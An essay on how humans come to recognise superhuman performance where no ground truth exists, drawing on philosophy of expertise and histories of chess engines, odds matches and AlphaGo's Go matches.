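# How humans come to recognize superhuman performance where no ground truth exists

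## What does "superhuman" mean where nothing settles who is better?

A system is superhuman at a task when it performs better than the best humans. Chess programs are superhuman, and other AI systems now write fiction, read medical scans and draft plans that would take years to play out. Superhuman work is harder to recognize in those fields than in chess, because the judges may be less skilled than the system and may have no score to check their judgments against.

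In 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then world champion, by 3.5 points to 2.5 (*Chess and Informatics*). A spectator who knew nothing about openings or endgames could read that result as well as a grandmaster could. In October 2019 the judges of the Booker Prize for fiction had to choose between two novels, Margaret Atwood's *The Testaments* and Bernardine Evaristo's *Girl, Woman, Other*. The rules allowed one winner, but after five hours the judges broke them and divided the prize, as DW's *Atwood, Evaristo share Booker Prize* (2019) and The Independent's *Booker Prize 2019* reported. "We couldn't separate them," the panel's chairman, Peter Florence, said in remarks that The National printed. The judges had no score to settle the question, and longer discussion could not have produced one, though it might have changed their minds.

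The Booker judges lacked ground truth, meaning a fact or outcome, independent of the judges' opinions, that shows which answer or performance is better. Here, a judge is any person, panel or program that evaluates work, and a performer is the person or machine whose work the judge evaluates.

### Three ways to lack ground truth

Sometimes the truth exists but is hidden or emerges only later. In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, David Manheim imagines a program that finds cancer on a scan where no human can see any. Scored against radiologists' readings, the finding counts as a mistake. A visible tumour a year later would show that the program was right, but only if somebody went back to check. Treatments are harder to judge, because a doctor who rejects a program's odd-looking prescription never learns what the drug would have done.

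In other cases, including many tests of language software, human labels stand in for the truth. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) describes how this worked for the reading test SQuAD1.1. Researchers collected at least three answers to each question from paid workers, then scored one worker's answer as the "human" performance and treated the rest as ground truth. The paper also reports plain errors in answer keys. One passage states that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the key gives "true" as the answer to whether washing your hair with it is bad, so a system that understood the passage would lose the point.

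Chess could have had the same problem. Manheim imagines that researchers in 1970 had decided to test chess engines (programs that play chess and evaluate positions) by asking grandmasters to grade their moves. The method would have worked for decades, because the grandmasters were better than the engines. By the late 1990s it would have begun to fail, and ten years later the grades would have been meaningless. Chess avoided this because engines can be compared by the results of their games against one another.

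There may also be no fact beyond people's judgment. The economist Tom Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, gives the example of a sentence, which means roughly what the average person believes it means, so a machine cannot discover that everyone has been misreading it. People have long disputed whether literary merit is like this. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026), which sorts tasks by how easily people can check them, sets poems and paintings aside as subjective "for the sake of tractability". That is reasonable for its purpose but leaves out the hardest case. If merit is a real but hidden property, every living critic could be wrong about a machine's novel. But if merit consists in the verdict of good critics, as David Hume is often read as holding, a novel cannot be better than one that all good critics would always rank above it.

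### How results arrive

How easily a judge can tell who is better depends on what results a contest produces and how often. Chess gives clear results, and players can repeat the contest as many times as they like. Poker can also be repeated, but the deal of the cards adds noise, which is random error that shrinks when many observations are averaged. Playing enough hands can therefore show who is better, though it may take a long time. Suppose a player's true advantage is *m* per hand and the result of a single hand has standard deviation *s*. After *n* hands, the average result has a standard error of *s*/√*n*, so the advantage is two standard errors above zero only when *n* reaches (2*s*/*m*)². For an advantage one hundredth the size of *s*, that is 40,000 hands.

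The same arithmetic applies to long-range strategy, but *n* stays near one. A government adopts one policy toward a rival and sees one outcome, perhaps twenty years later, that depends on luck and other people's choices as well as the quality of the advice. Nobody can rerun the twenty years with a different adviser. Bias is a further problem, because averaging more judgments does not remove an error they share. If all the assessors of a policy admire boldness, adding more of them will not correct the average.

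For literature no result ever arrives. Sales, prizes and reputations arrive, but they are records of what people bought and thought.

Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives a related list of what makes a task easy to verify, and so easy to train an AI system on: objective truth, fast checking, checking at scale, low noise, and a way of ranking many solutions. Chess does well on all of these, but poker results are too noisy, and strategy can't be checked quickly or at scale. The essay describes objective truth as everyone agreeing on what good solutions are, but agreement is a weaker standard. Grandmasters could have agreed about a move and been wrong, and people had to play games to find such mistakes.

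### Better than whom?

Even where ground truth exists, "superhuman" needs a comparison group, and writers choose very different ones. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) measures AI against a well-educated adult. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) uses a scale. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, a "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" system the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms every human. Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, but the copy of the scale in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) places it among the virtuosos, one level below superhuman.

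Claims that language software outperforms people have often rested on much less evidence. Declerck and colleagues examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks. The best systems outscored people on six of them. On one task, the human score came from 100 questions, about 3% of those the machines answered. On another, "better than humans" meant better than crowd workers earning $3.60 an hour.

Cunningham formally separates four senses of "superhuman". Here *a* is the correct answer to a question, and error is the average squared distance from *a* over many questions.

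| Sense | The machine's error is no larger than |
|---|---|
| Weak | the average of the individual people's errors |
| Medium | the error of the people's averaged answer |
| Strong | the error of the single best person |
| Super-strong | the error left if, on each question, whoever came closest had answered |

Either the medium or the strong standard can be harder to meet, since the best individual may do better or worse than the crowd's average. A machine can meet the weak standard just by imitating people and averaging out their noise. The super-strong standard is the interesting one because it requires an answer that nobody in the group could have supplied.

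All four senses depend on the correct answer *a*, so none of these errors has a value without one. Replacing *a* with the average human answer doesn't solve the problem, because the average then has zero error by construction, and a machine can match the crowd but never beat it. A machine that copied the average would still outscore every individual who ever departs from it, and so would look superhuman just for giving the average answer.

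One formal definition of superhuman AI relies partly on expert judgment. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) calls a general AI superhuman if it outperforms a representative human player in at least one game, loses out to that player in none, and in every game uses a strategy that experts in the game would not rate below average. Expert opinion sets only a minimum standard here, because the games have payoffs that show whether the AI outperforms the human. For a novel, which has no such payoffs, expert opinion alone would have to decide.

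### Expecting a win without foreseeing the moves

In the 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, makes a good argument that a weak judge can hold a meaningful belief about a much stronger performer. Suppose Kasparov plays an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak at chess to tell the two apart by their moves, and he would guess the same next move for either man, whichever looked best to him. He explains his belief that Kasparov is better as a belief about how the game will end. He puts more probability on the final positions in which Kasparov has won, and a loss or a draw would count against that belief.

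He compares this to a friend driving him to the airport through a city he does not know. He can predict that they will reach the airport even though he cannot predict any of the turns, provided the friend wants to get him there, plans competently and knows the roads.

The argument depends on being able to define success in advance. Someone who believes that a machine is a better novelist than Atwood does not need to predict what it will write next, just as Yudkowsky did not need to predict Kasparov's moves. But they do need to specify which books would count as success, and nobody can do that without appealing to someone's taste. They could instead predict that the machine's next book will win the Booker Prize, or that readers will still buy it in a hundred years. These predictions can fail, but they are about judges and readers, and a machine that had merely learned what judges like would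 satisfy them equally well. Strategy is an intermediate case. Whether an alliance survives until 2050 is a definite outcome, but that one result should only slightly change a belief about the strategist's skill.

### Choosing between experts

Philosophers have studied a version of this problem in which the performers are human. Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) asks whether a novice with no usable opinions on a subject can be justified in trusting one of two supposed experts more when they contradict each other. Goldman lists five sources of evidence: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records. He sets aside people whose expertise is a skill, such as violinists, and defines an expert partly as someone with many true beliefs about the subject. His analysis therefore applies directly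 to a strategic adviser but only by extension to a novelist.

He thinks track records may be the novice's best source. Today it takes an astronomer to say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to check. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something, and the novice can see this without learning astronomy. The novice can then also trust the people whom proven experts train or vouch for.

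C. Thi Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2018) describes "cognitive islands", domains in which only experts can identify other experts. A domain is an island when outsiders have no test they can interpret and it has no links to another domain that offers such a test. Particle physics is not an island because, although outsiders cannot assess it directly, nuclear engineers rely on it and anyone can see whether a reactor works. Nguyen considers aesthetics one of the most likely islands, because no neighbouring field breaks down when jazz critics are wrong. He places high finance close by, as a "cognitive swamp" where tests exist but are so obscure that outsiders may go a long time without a usable one.

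An island by definition lacks track records, one of the five sources, and without them credentials don't help either. A credential shows that established authorities found a candidate's methods and beliefs acceptable, which is useful evidence only if those authorities were reliable.

Agreement among experts is more doubtful as evidence. Suppose one expert already believes a claim, *H*. According to Goldman, a second expert's agreement is further evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree when *H* is true than when it is false. Disciples who repeat whatever their master thinks add no evidence, however many there are. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, concedes that going by the numbers is often a bad idea, but argues that the principle behind Goldman's reasoning does not hold in general and that the formal proof needs an illegitimate assumption. Goldman's test is also hard to apply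 to novels because it assumes that *H* is either true or false. Goldman notes that if scientists' beliefs came entirely from negotiation with other scientists, their agreement would never count as extra evidence. He calls that view of science extreme, but many sensible people hold the same view of literary reputation.

Arguments still provide some evidence of expertise. A novice who cannot follow the evidence can notice that one side answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, and tentatively infer that the first side knows more. Goldman warns that quickness and polish produce the same impression, and a fluent machine is both quick and polished.

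Evidence of bias holds up best here, since a judge can find out who pays an expert without knowing who is right. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. That gap is suspicious even to someone who doesn't know how well the drugs work. But evidence of bias only gives a novice reason to discount some experts, and can't show that any expert is good. Some philosophers have given up on the problem of how novices can judge experts. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* doubts that novices can reliably use conflicting testimony to reach a better justified judgment.

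Nguyen is more hopeful about judges who already know something. In one of his examples, a friend, Xiu, looks at a painting he believes he has exhausted and points out details he missed, and he can then see for himself that they matter. If this keeps happening, he has reason to think she is more perceptive than he is, and perhaps to defer to her by accepting her verdict on a case he cannot confirm himself.

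The method works only if the judge's own taste is roughly sound. A judge with bad taste will be impressed by people who extend it, learn from them, and grow more confident each time they agree with him. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and it can start without laziness or bad faith. Relying on one's own taste also rules out a generally accepted licence for experts on a cognitive island. Two groups of readers with different sensibilities will trust different critics, and they have no authority they both accept to settle the disagreement.

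## How did chess players come to accept that machines were stronger?

Chess players accepted the superiority of machines in three respects, at different times. Between the late 1980s and about 2006, they accepted that machines could beat the best humans. They were slower to trust an engine's verdict on a single move over a grandmaster's, starting with a few simple endgames in the 1970s and extending to almost every position by the late 2010s. Admiration for the way machines played became common only after the program AlphaZero appeared in December 2017. Losing matches did not persuade players on the last two points, because many believed that machines won by fast calculation and had little grasp of strategy.

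### Losing to machines

In 1963 three Soviet grandmasters debated on Moscow television whether the world champion in 2000 would be a man or a machine. Yuri Averbakh expected machines to be able to compete with grandmasters within about 35 years, and David Bronstein expected separate championships for humans and machines. Vasily Smyslov, a former world champion, argued that no machine could play better chess than a man, just as no mechanical composer could rival human imagination. *Chess and Computers*, by the historian Edward Winter, reprints a report of the debate, along with Bobby Fischer's view from 1968. Fischer thought a computer could become champion, since that could hardly be as difficult as putting a man on the moon, but he hoped it would not happen in his lifetime.

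Garry Kasparov held to Smyslov's view long after machines had started to beat strong players. In 1985 he played 32 chess computers at once in Hamburg and won every game. Three years later the computer Deep Thought beat Bent Larsen, a Danish grandmaster who had been one of the world's best players. Kasparov responded that "a computer will never beat Karpov or me", according to the Internet Chess Club's *A Chronology of Computer Chess* (2025). In a 1989 interview that Winter translates, he said that no program would ever surpass human intelligence, which for him included intuition and imagination. He asked whether anyone could see a machine writing a novel or poetry.

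Ludwig Steinkohl, a reader of Winter's column, reported in 1989 that entrants in German, Austrian and Swiss tournaments were refusing to play computers. They wanted to raise their ratings, and games against computers did not count, so their refusals are poor evidence that they thought themselves stronger than the machines.

Kasparov lost his first game against IBM's Deep Blue in 1996 but won the match 4–2. During the 1997 rematch, which he lost by a single point, he accused IBM of cheating. He thought one of the computer's moves was too good for a machine to have found, and he was sure that a strong human had helped choose it. He never proved this. The sociologist Fabian Anicker (2025) explains in *When machines take over* why the accusation could seem plausible. Engines of the time calculated far more positions than a person could, but they evaluated them using rules that programmers had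 written with help from chess masters, and much of what a master knows does not fit into such rules. Advice from a grandmaster might well have made Deep Blue stronger.

Deep Blue's win over Kasparov in 1997 was weak evidence of who was stronger. The machine finished only half a point above an even score, and if two equal players draw half their games, either player's score over six games has a standard deviation of about 0.87 points. Kasparov led 6.5 to 5.5 across the 1996 and 1997 matches, although IBM had upgraded Deep Blue in between. The 1997 match did show that a reigning world champion could lose to a computer under serious conditions.

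For a few more years, grandmasters could still hope to win. *How computers changed the world of chess* (Kelemen, 2025) says they avoided tactical complications and aimed for slow strategic advantages, which engines tended to miss. Then the scores became lopsided. IEEE Spectrum's *Rise of the Machines* reported that in Bilbao in October 2004, the special-purpose computer Hydra and the commercial program Fritz, which ran on a laptop, each scored 3.5 out of 4 against leading grandmasters.

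The following June, Hydra played six games in London against Michael Adams, the world number seven. Before the match, grandmaster Arno Nickel still argued in ChessBase's *GM Arno Nickel* that Adams could win. Adams drew one game and lost five, according to ChessBase's *Adams vs Hydra* (2005). By the same calculation as before, Hydra's 5.5 out of 6 is almost three standard deviations above an even score. The Independent reported that after the first loss Adams said "you really have to play the perfect game" against such a machine. Chess Scotland (2005) noted that he had not tried an anti-computer style, and that the games looked like a match between two strong grandmasters with Hydra in control.

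Kelemen counts Ruslan Ponomariov's victory over Fritz in a 2005 team event as the last human win against an engine under regular conditions. In 2006 Vladimir Kramnik, the reigning world champion, lost a match to Deep Fritz 4–2 without winning a game. By then some observers had stopped asking who would win, and Mark Weeks wrote in *The Year 2005 in Review* that it was "high time" for human players to consider accepting odds from the machines.

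### What odds matches measure

A player who gives odds starts the game with a handicap, usually a missing piece. Masters used to give odds to amateurs, so a grandmaster who accepts odds from an engine has already conceded that the engine is stronger, and the match tests how much stronger it is.

Matches on equal terms can't answer that question once one side wins nearly everything. The reason lies in the Elo system of chess ratings, whose mathematics the computer scientist Kenneth Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, explains. If one player's rating is *x* points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected share of the points is

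*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*x*/400)).

The Elo formula gives equal players an expected score of 50% each, and a 100-point advantage raises the stronger player's to 64%. When the gap is already large, extra points barely change the expected score. Anicker puts Magnus Carlsen's peak rating, the highest any human has reached, at 2882, and the estimated rating of Stockfish, the strongest engine, at 3642 in April 2025. That 760-point gap gives Stockfish an expected score of 98.8%, and another 100 points would raise it only to 99.3%. With either gap, the most likely result of a ten-game match is 10–0. Stockfish's rating also comes from games against other engines, so the 760-point gap is only an estimate.

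If the engine starts the game without one of its pieces, its expected score falls back toward 50%. The score is most sensitive to differences in strength near 50%, so a few dozen games reveal a good deal. The size of the handicap that makes the match even then measures the gap in strength between the engine and its opponent.

Most recent odds games involve Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, with settings and networks that volunteers have adapted for playing with missing pieces. In 2025 the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura lost to it 14–2 in fast games in which it started without a knight. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds programs on his home computers, judged in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025) that a rook would be the right handicap for Nakamura at that speed, but he had underestimated the engine. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes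 trilogy with Leela* reports that Nakamura also lost the rook-odds match, by 9.5 to 4.5, although a hardware upgrade had helped the machine.

Humans do better against Leela in slower games. In November 2025, players in Jerusalem faced Leela at rook odds with 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), Leela won 18 of the 31 games, drew eight and lost five against opponents with an average rating of 2166. A player without the handicap would need a rating of about 2321 to expect that score. In every game a human won, the human's accuracy score was at least 97%, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with scores above 90%. Kaufman estimates that at this speed a human would need a rating of about 2400 to match Leela at rook odds, or about 2600 at knight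 odds.

In blitz, the rook-odds program had a performance rating of about 2909 against grandmasters from the world's top 50. The difference of nearly 600 points shows that the gap between humans and engines depends on how long the humans have to think, so no single handicap can describe it. A larger handicap followed in March 2026, when Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could finish ahead over 30 blitz games in which Leela started without its queen and the human without a knight. Several grandmasters tried, but only Jeffery Xiong succeeded, scoring 20–14 (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess*, 2026).

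Odds matches also test a somewhat different skill from ordinary chess, namely how well an engine can beat fallible people. An engine that starts a rook down is objectively losing, and if it always chose the best move against perfect defence, it would often just lose more slowly. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler observes that in odds games finding the best moves matters much less than maintaining tension, and that the engine often has to accept an even worse position to create winning chances.

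### Trusting the verdict on a move

Grandmasters first had to accept a machine's judgment over their own in the endgame of king and queen against king and rook. This endgame has only four pieces, so a computer can work out every position to the end, and Ken Thompson, who programmed the chess machine Belle, did so. His table showed that the defending rook could often move far from its king in safety and delay its capture for up to 31 moves. Players had long believed that the rook had to stay close. Regan recounts that in 1978 Thompson challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne to win with the queen against this defence within the 50 moves that the rules allowed. Browne failed, but after extensive study he tried again and captured the rook on the fiftieth move. Accepting the table took little trust, because its entries were ground truth and a sceptic could test them at the board.

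Forced checkmates are also easy to confirm, since anyone can play through the moves. In the 1990s Winter tried a 25-franc chess CD-ROM on famous old games. Johannes Zukertort had won one of them in 1883 with a bishop capture that a later annotator gave two exclamation marks. The program almost immediately gave a rook check instead, which forces mate in seven. Most admirers of the game had missed the mate, though an analyst in Beirut had published it in 1957.

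Most positions have neither a complete table nor a forced mate, and for these an engine produces only a number. It looks ahead through possible sequences of moves and applies a formula to the position at the end of each one. In the engines of that period, the formula added up the values of the pieces and adjusted for factors such as king safety. The engine then works backward, assuming each side chooses its best move, to a single value, usually in hundredths of a pawn. It repeats this process at increasing depths, and the value can change each time. A strong reply just beyond the current depth does not affect the value.

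Kasparov responded to his defeat by putting humans and engines on the same side. In 1998 he played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, under a format he called Advanced Chess, in which each player consulted a computer during the game. The human was meant to supply strategy and the machine to catch tactical errors. Anicker writes that players at the time accepted an engine's judgment as authoritative only in certain positions, such as those that demanded heavy calculation, and gave more weight to the joint opinion of a grandmaster and an engine.

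The same division of labour could fail in preparation, where players and their assistants use engines to analyse openings before a match and memorize the results. In the eighth game of his 2004 world title defence against Peter Leko, Kramnik played quickly from memory in a sharp opening, the Marshall Attack. On move 24 he gave up his queen for a rook, expecting a pawn close to promotion to compensate. According to ChessBase's *Game 8* (2004), his preparation ended with Leko's 25th move, and by then his position was already lost. Leko sacrificed a bishop on the next move and won on move 32.

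After the game the commentator Mig Greengard wondered how Kramnik's team could have missed the refutation when Fritz found it in 20 seconds. Mathias Feist, one of Fritz's programmers, replied that this was one line among dozens. The moves leading up to the critical position were forced, so the team might have stopped its analysis a little earlier, where an engine would have needed a very long time to find the problem. If so, the team never ran the engine on the critical position, and the engine had not misjudged it. Feist also suggested that the team might have found the flaw and Kramnik forgot the correction.

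Kelemen, writing two decades later, presents it as settled that Kramnik's team did not leave the computer running long enough, while Leko's team ran its analysis for longer and found the win. But the 2004 report describes Leko using a lot of time and finding the attack at the board, and The New York Sun timed one of his earlier decisions at 50 minutes. The newspaper's suggestion that the win was too deep for a computer is also hard to reconcile with what Fritz did in 20 seconds. Whatever happened in preparation, Kramnik relied on an earlier evaluation when he could have used his own time to check it.

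In April of the same year, Smyslov, who had been sceptical in 1963, was going over one of his wins for a book of his best games. He had considered it one of his finest, but with a computer he found one mistake after another. "Yes, the computer can outdo anyone now," he said. One of Winter's readers set this remark beside the report of the television debate.

Broadcasters took longer to defer to engines. Anicker studied about 271 hours of commentary from 11 elite events between 2013 and 2024. At the 2013 world championship, the commentators worked without engines and defended this as offering "the human take", even though any viewer with a computer could refute them at once. The 2014 championship introduced an evaluation bar beside the board, which became the standard solution. The bar shows how strongly the engine favours one side, but not its preferred move. Commentators now usually start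 from the bar and retract or soften an opinion when the bar moves against them. When they praise a move the engine rates poorly, they may call it good "practically speaking", a phrase Anicker found 24 times.

The practice still has critics, who would rather watch a game from the players' point of view. Kelemen reports that its defenders include the commentator Levy Rozman, who wants people to be able to follow the score of a chess game in a loud bar.

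Websites and broadcasts also grade human games for "accuracy", which is roughly how closely a player's moves match the moves the engine rates best. A human can at best equal the engine on this scale, and a move better than the engine's would lower the score. Anicker notes that the evaluation of a given position can change with each new generation of engines, so the standard is not fixed.

The decline of human-engine teams best shows when humans lost authority over individual moves. A person who can improve an engine's choices has some reason not to defer to it. During the 2024 world championship, a former challenger for the title recalled that about ten years earlier, with his own knowledge and a normal laptop, he would not have feared a supercomputer. Now, he said, even with a supercomputer's help, he was "not sure that the supercomputer alone isn't more useful". Vincent Keymer, a top-20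 player, had said in 2023 that humans could no longer correct engines. Anicker puts the change earlier, arguing that by 2017 human intervention could only make the machines play worse. These are recollections and opinions rather than results, but the players had an obvious interest in believing that humans could still help.

### Admiring how machines play

Individual machine moves earned praise early. In 1967 the English journalist Leonard Barden called a rook capture by a Moscow program "undoubtedly the most brilliant move ever made by a computer", though computers still played weakly then. Thirty years later engines could beat the world champion, but according to Anicker, players often found their style ugly, materialistic and hard to follow. By 2005 opinion was improving, and machines were praised for playing like people. IEEE Spectrum wrote that their once bizarre moves increasingly resembled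 those of "very smart humans", and ChessBase titled its interview with Adams after his defeat *'Hydra is the Kasparov of computers'* (2005).

AlphaZero changed what people praised in chess machines. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, developed it from its Go program AlphaGo and gave it the rules of chess but no human advice about how to evaluate positions. It started by playing random moves against itself and adjusted its evaluations based on the results. Within hours it was stronger than Stockfish, then the leading engine, while searching only a fraction as many positions. Kelemen describes its style as aggressive and dynamic, and writes that it exploited the long-term, intangible advantages that players had regarded as the last human edge. Because it had not learned those ideas from humans, nobody could explain its strategy as human knowledge combined with fast calculation.

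In 1989 Kasparov denied that machines could have intuition or imagination, but in 2019 he spoke of a "knowledge revolution". That year Sadler and Natasha Regan published *Game Changer*, a book about AlphaZero's games, and players began to study the games as they had studied those of past masters. All these admirers knew the moves came from a machine that had already beaten the strongest engine, and this may have influenced their opinion of its style.

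Grandmasters' own games are stronger evidence. Conventional teaching held that players should occupy the centre, and that early pawn moves at the edge of the board were slow and potentially weakening. AlphaZero and Leela often pushed those edge pawns to restrict their opponents. Grandmasters adopted the plan almost immediately, according to Anicker, and it is now common in elite chess. They were risking their own results in positions no engine had analysed for them, so they needed to understand when the plan worked. This resembles Nguyen's example of the friend who points out details in a painting, because the players could defer to the machine at first and later see the plan's merit for themselves.

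Chess players did not adopt every feature of engine play. *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (Cerioli, Lee and Servedio, 2025) measured tension through the network of interactions between pieces and found that the best engines kept it much higher, and for longer, than top grandmasters did. A likely reason is that humans have to keep recalculating every unresolved threat while the clock runs.

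### Playing with engines in 2025 and 2026

Tournament rules ban engines during play, but professionals rely on them beforehand. According to TechSpot, masters often play the first 10 to 20 moves from memory. They may not know the reasons for those moves. The German grandmaster Jan Gustafsson calls uncritical use of engine suggestions "hitting spacebar", after the key that plays the engine's top move. A player who prepares this way looks strong until the opponent plays a move the player hasn't prepared for. A commentator at the 2024 world championship called the disconnect between computer preparation and a player's own understanding "terrible".

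Both players can prepare with equally strong engines, so the engine's first choice rarely surprises anyone. Many players now look for moves that it ranks slightly lower but that their opponents are unlikely to have studied. "Now they're going for surprises," the chess writer Peter Doggers told Bloomberg, as quoted by TechSpot. This is a limited form of resistance, because the players still use the engine to make sure the odd move is safe. They use their own judgment to guess which safe move a particular opponent will handle badly.

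The same judgment matters when time is short. In the last round of Norway Chess 2025, Fabiano Caruana had about a minute left against the world champion, Gukesh Dommaraju, who had only seconds. Caruana could not find the winning continuation, so he pushed a pawn, knowing that the move probably allowed a draw. The engine's evaluation dropped sharply, but Gukesh was surprised, made a mistake and lost. Caruana called the move a "cheap trap" that would have failed if his opponent had had 30 seconds. Although it was a mistake against best play, it was a good bet against Gukesh with so little time left. Leela's odds programs use similar moves to recover from a missing rook.

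Magnus Carlsen has gone further and promoted freestyle chess, which shuffles the starting position and makes memorized openings largely useless. He won its world championship in February 2026 after surviving a game against Caruana in which, The Spectator reported, he had been in desperate trouble.

The classical world championship match between Gukesh and Javokhir Sindarov in November and December 2026 has included both deep preparation and deliberate departures from it. The players still employ human assistants, called seconds. *The hour of the seconds* (ChessBase, 2026) named the Uzbek grandmaster Abdusattorov as one of Sindarov's. After the third game, Sindarov admitted that Gukesh had prepared better (*Gukesh out-prepares Sindarov as third game ends in draw*, The Pioneer, 2026). Ben Tippett writes in *Javokhir Sindarov Is Putting The Pressure On Gukesh Dommaraju* (Defector, 2026) that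 preparation partly means understanding why the moves in the preparation file are supposed to be good.

In the sixth game Sindarov, already leading, chose the Hyperaccelerated Dragon, an opening that some consider inferior for Black at the highest level and that had last appeared in a title match almost 70 years earlier. Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 6* (2026) reports that Gukesh spent nearly 24 minutes on one early reply, ran short of time later and resigned on move 25. In the ninth game Gukesh, two points behind, tried a rare opening of his own. Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 9* (2026) says that he gained a slight edge, lost it and came close to defeat with both players very short of time. The game ended in a draw after Sindarov lost his advantage on move 32 by overlooking that Black's queen was defending a pawn, an error that a spectator with an engine on a phone could have pointed out at once.

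## How was superiority recognized in Go, backgammon and poker?

Go professionals came to accept that machines were better because the program AlphaGo kept winning with moves they would have called mistakes. A win proves less in backgammon and poker, where the weaker player often wins by luck. Backgammon experts instead learned to trust computer simulations of individual positions, and poker researchers found a way to subtract much of the luck from a program's winnings.

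### A move that looked like a mistake

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A stone's value may not become clear for a hundred moves, so strong players choose moves largely by feel. DeepMind trained AlphaGo on thousands of expert games and then had it play against versions of itself. In March 2016, it won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean player with 18 world titles, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*.

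Even expert commentators had trouble seeing who was ahead. Michael Redmond, an American professional of the highest rank who covered the match in English, called the first game "very close" shortly before Lee resigned. Scientific American's *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion* describes DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, shaking his head at the comment. Unlike the public, his team could see AlphaGo's own evaluation, and he knew the program was winning.

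At move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo put a black stone on the fifth line from the right-hand edge, diagonally next to a white one. Players usually value the corners and edges most, and the move seemed to leave the whole right side open to Lee. According to *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, an essay written at the time of the match, Redmond thought somebody had relayed the move wrongly. The essay's writer first took it for a beginner's move. Lee left his chair with his clock running and took more than 15 minutes to reply. One piece of hearsay fits these reactions. A poster in emeraldemon's forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind* had seen comments that Gu Li and other Chinese professionals had laughed at one of AlphaGo's moves, and wondered whether it was this one.

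Opinion changed within a day. AlphaGo won, and Redmond praised "a beautiful, innovative game" (Google, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, 2016). Kierulf called move 37 creative on the day of the game (*AlphaGo Don't Care*, 2016). The next day Redmond told the American Go E-Journal that the move had surprised him and that the whole game was "exquisite", although until the middle game he had thought Lee had a good chance of winning. Lee later said he had believed AlphaGo was merely a machine calculating probabilities until move 37 changed his mind.

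By then the judges had seen where the stone ended up, but they had also learned who won. A win is good evidence about a player but much weaker evidence about one move among 211. Accounts of what move 37 achieved still differ. Google DeepMind (2026) calls it decisive, because about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* denied that the move had won the game, and cited expert commentary that put Lee ahead for several stretches afterwards. Lee said that he never felt he was leading, according to American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016). *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* also asked who, apart from AlphaGo, could now check the human commentators. A few years later another engine, KataGo, could be used for this, and AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that it would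 have made one other exchange first and then played the same move.

The result of the fourth game seems to have misled the judges in Lee's favour. Lee played move 78, AlphaGo replied with a serious mistake and lost, and Redmond called Lee's move "really brilliant". *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that Redmond kept studying the move and by the next day was convinced that it did not actually work, though many players still know it as "God's Touch".

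By the fifth game, some people had become wary of calling any AlphaGo move an error. Google wrote in its match log that an early move "looked like a mistake" but might have been a creative new idea. Redmond thought AlphaGo had gone wrong, much as it had in the game it lost. AlphaGo won, but the win did not settle whether the move was a mistake.

### Sixty wins and new openings

At the end of December 2016, an anonymous player called Master began beating top professionals in fast games on two Go websites. It beat Ke Jie, then the world number one. Gu Li lost to it and offered 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) to any human who could win, according to Scientific American's *Secret Test of Google AI Bot Stops Top Go Players*. On January 4, DeepMind revealed that Master was a new version of AlphaGo. China Daily's *Secret identity of Go 'master' revealed* (2017) reported that Master beat Gu Li that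 day for its 60th straight win.

Sixty games give much stronger evidence than five. A player with a 95% chance of winning each game would win 60 in a row less than 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). Some reports counted one of the games as a tie because the opponent's internet connection had failed, but this barely weakens the evidence. The speed of the games matters more. Rémi Coulom, who writes Go programs, said that a fast pace favours computers, though he expected the results to largely hold in slow games.

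Professionals soon tried AlphaGo's openings in their own games, where a bad idea could lose them the game. One was an early invasion of the opponent's corner, at the point on the third line from both edges. Textbooks advised against it in the opening because the usual sequence secures the corner but lets the opponent build a strong position outside. AlphaGo left out some of the usual moves, which kept most of the gain in the corner and gave the opponent less outside. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) reports that at least one professional had played this version in an official game by April 2017. The Korean professional Kim Jiseok had also won a tournament game with AlphaGo's treatment of the "Magic Sword", a notoriously complicated corner sequence.

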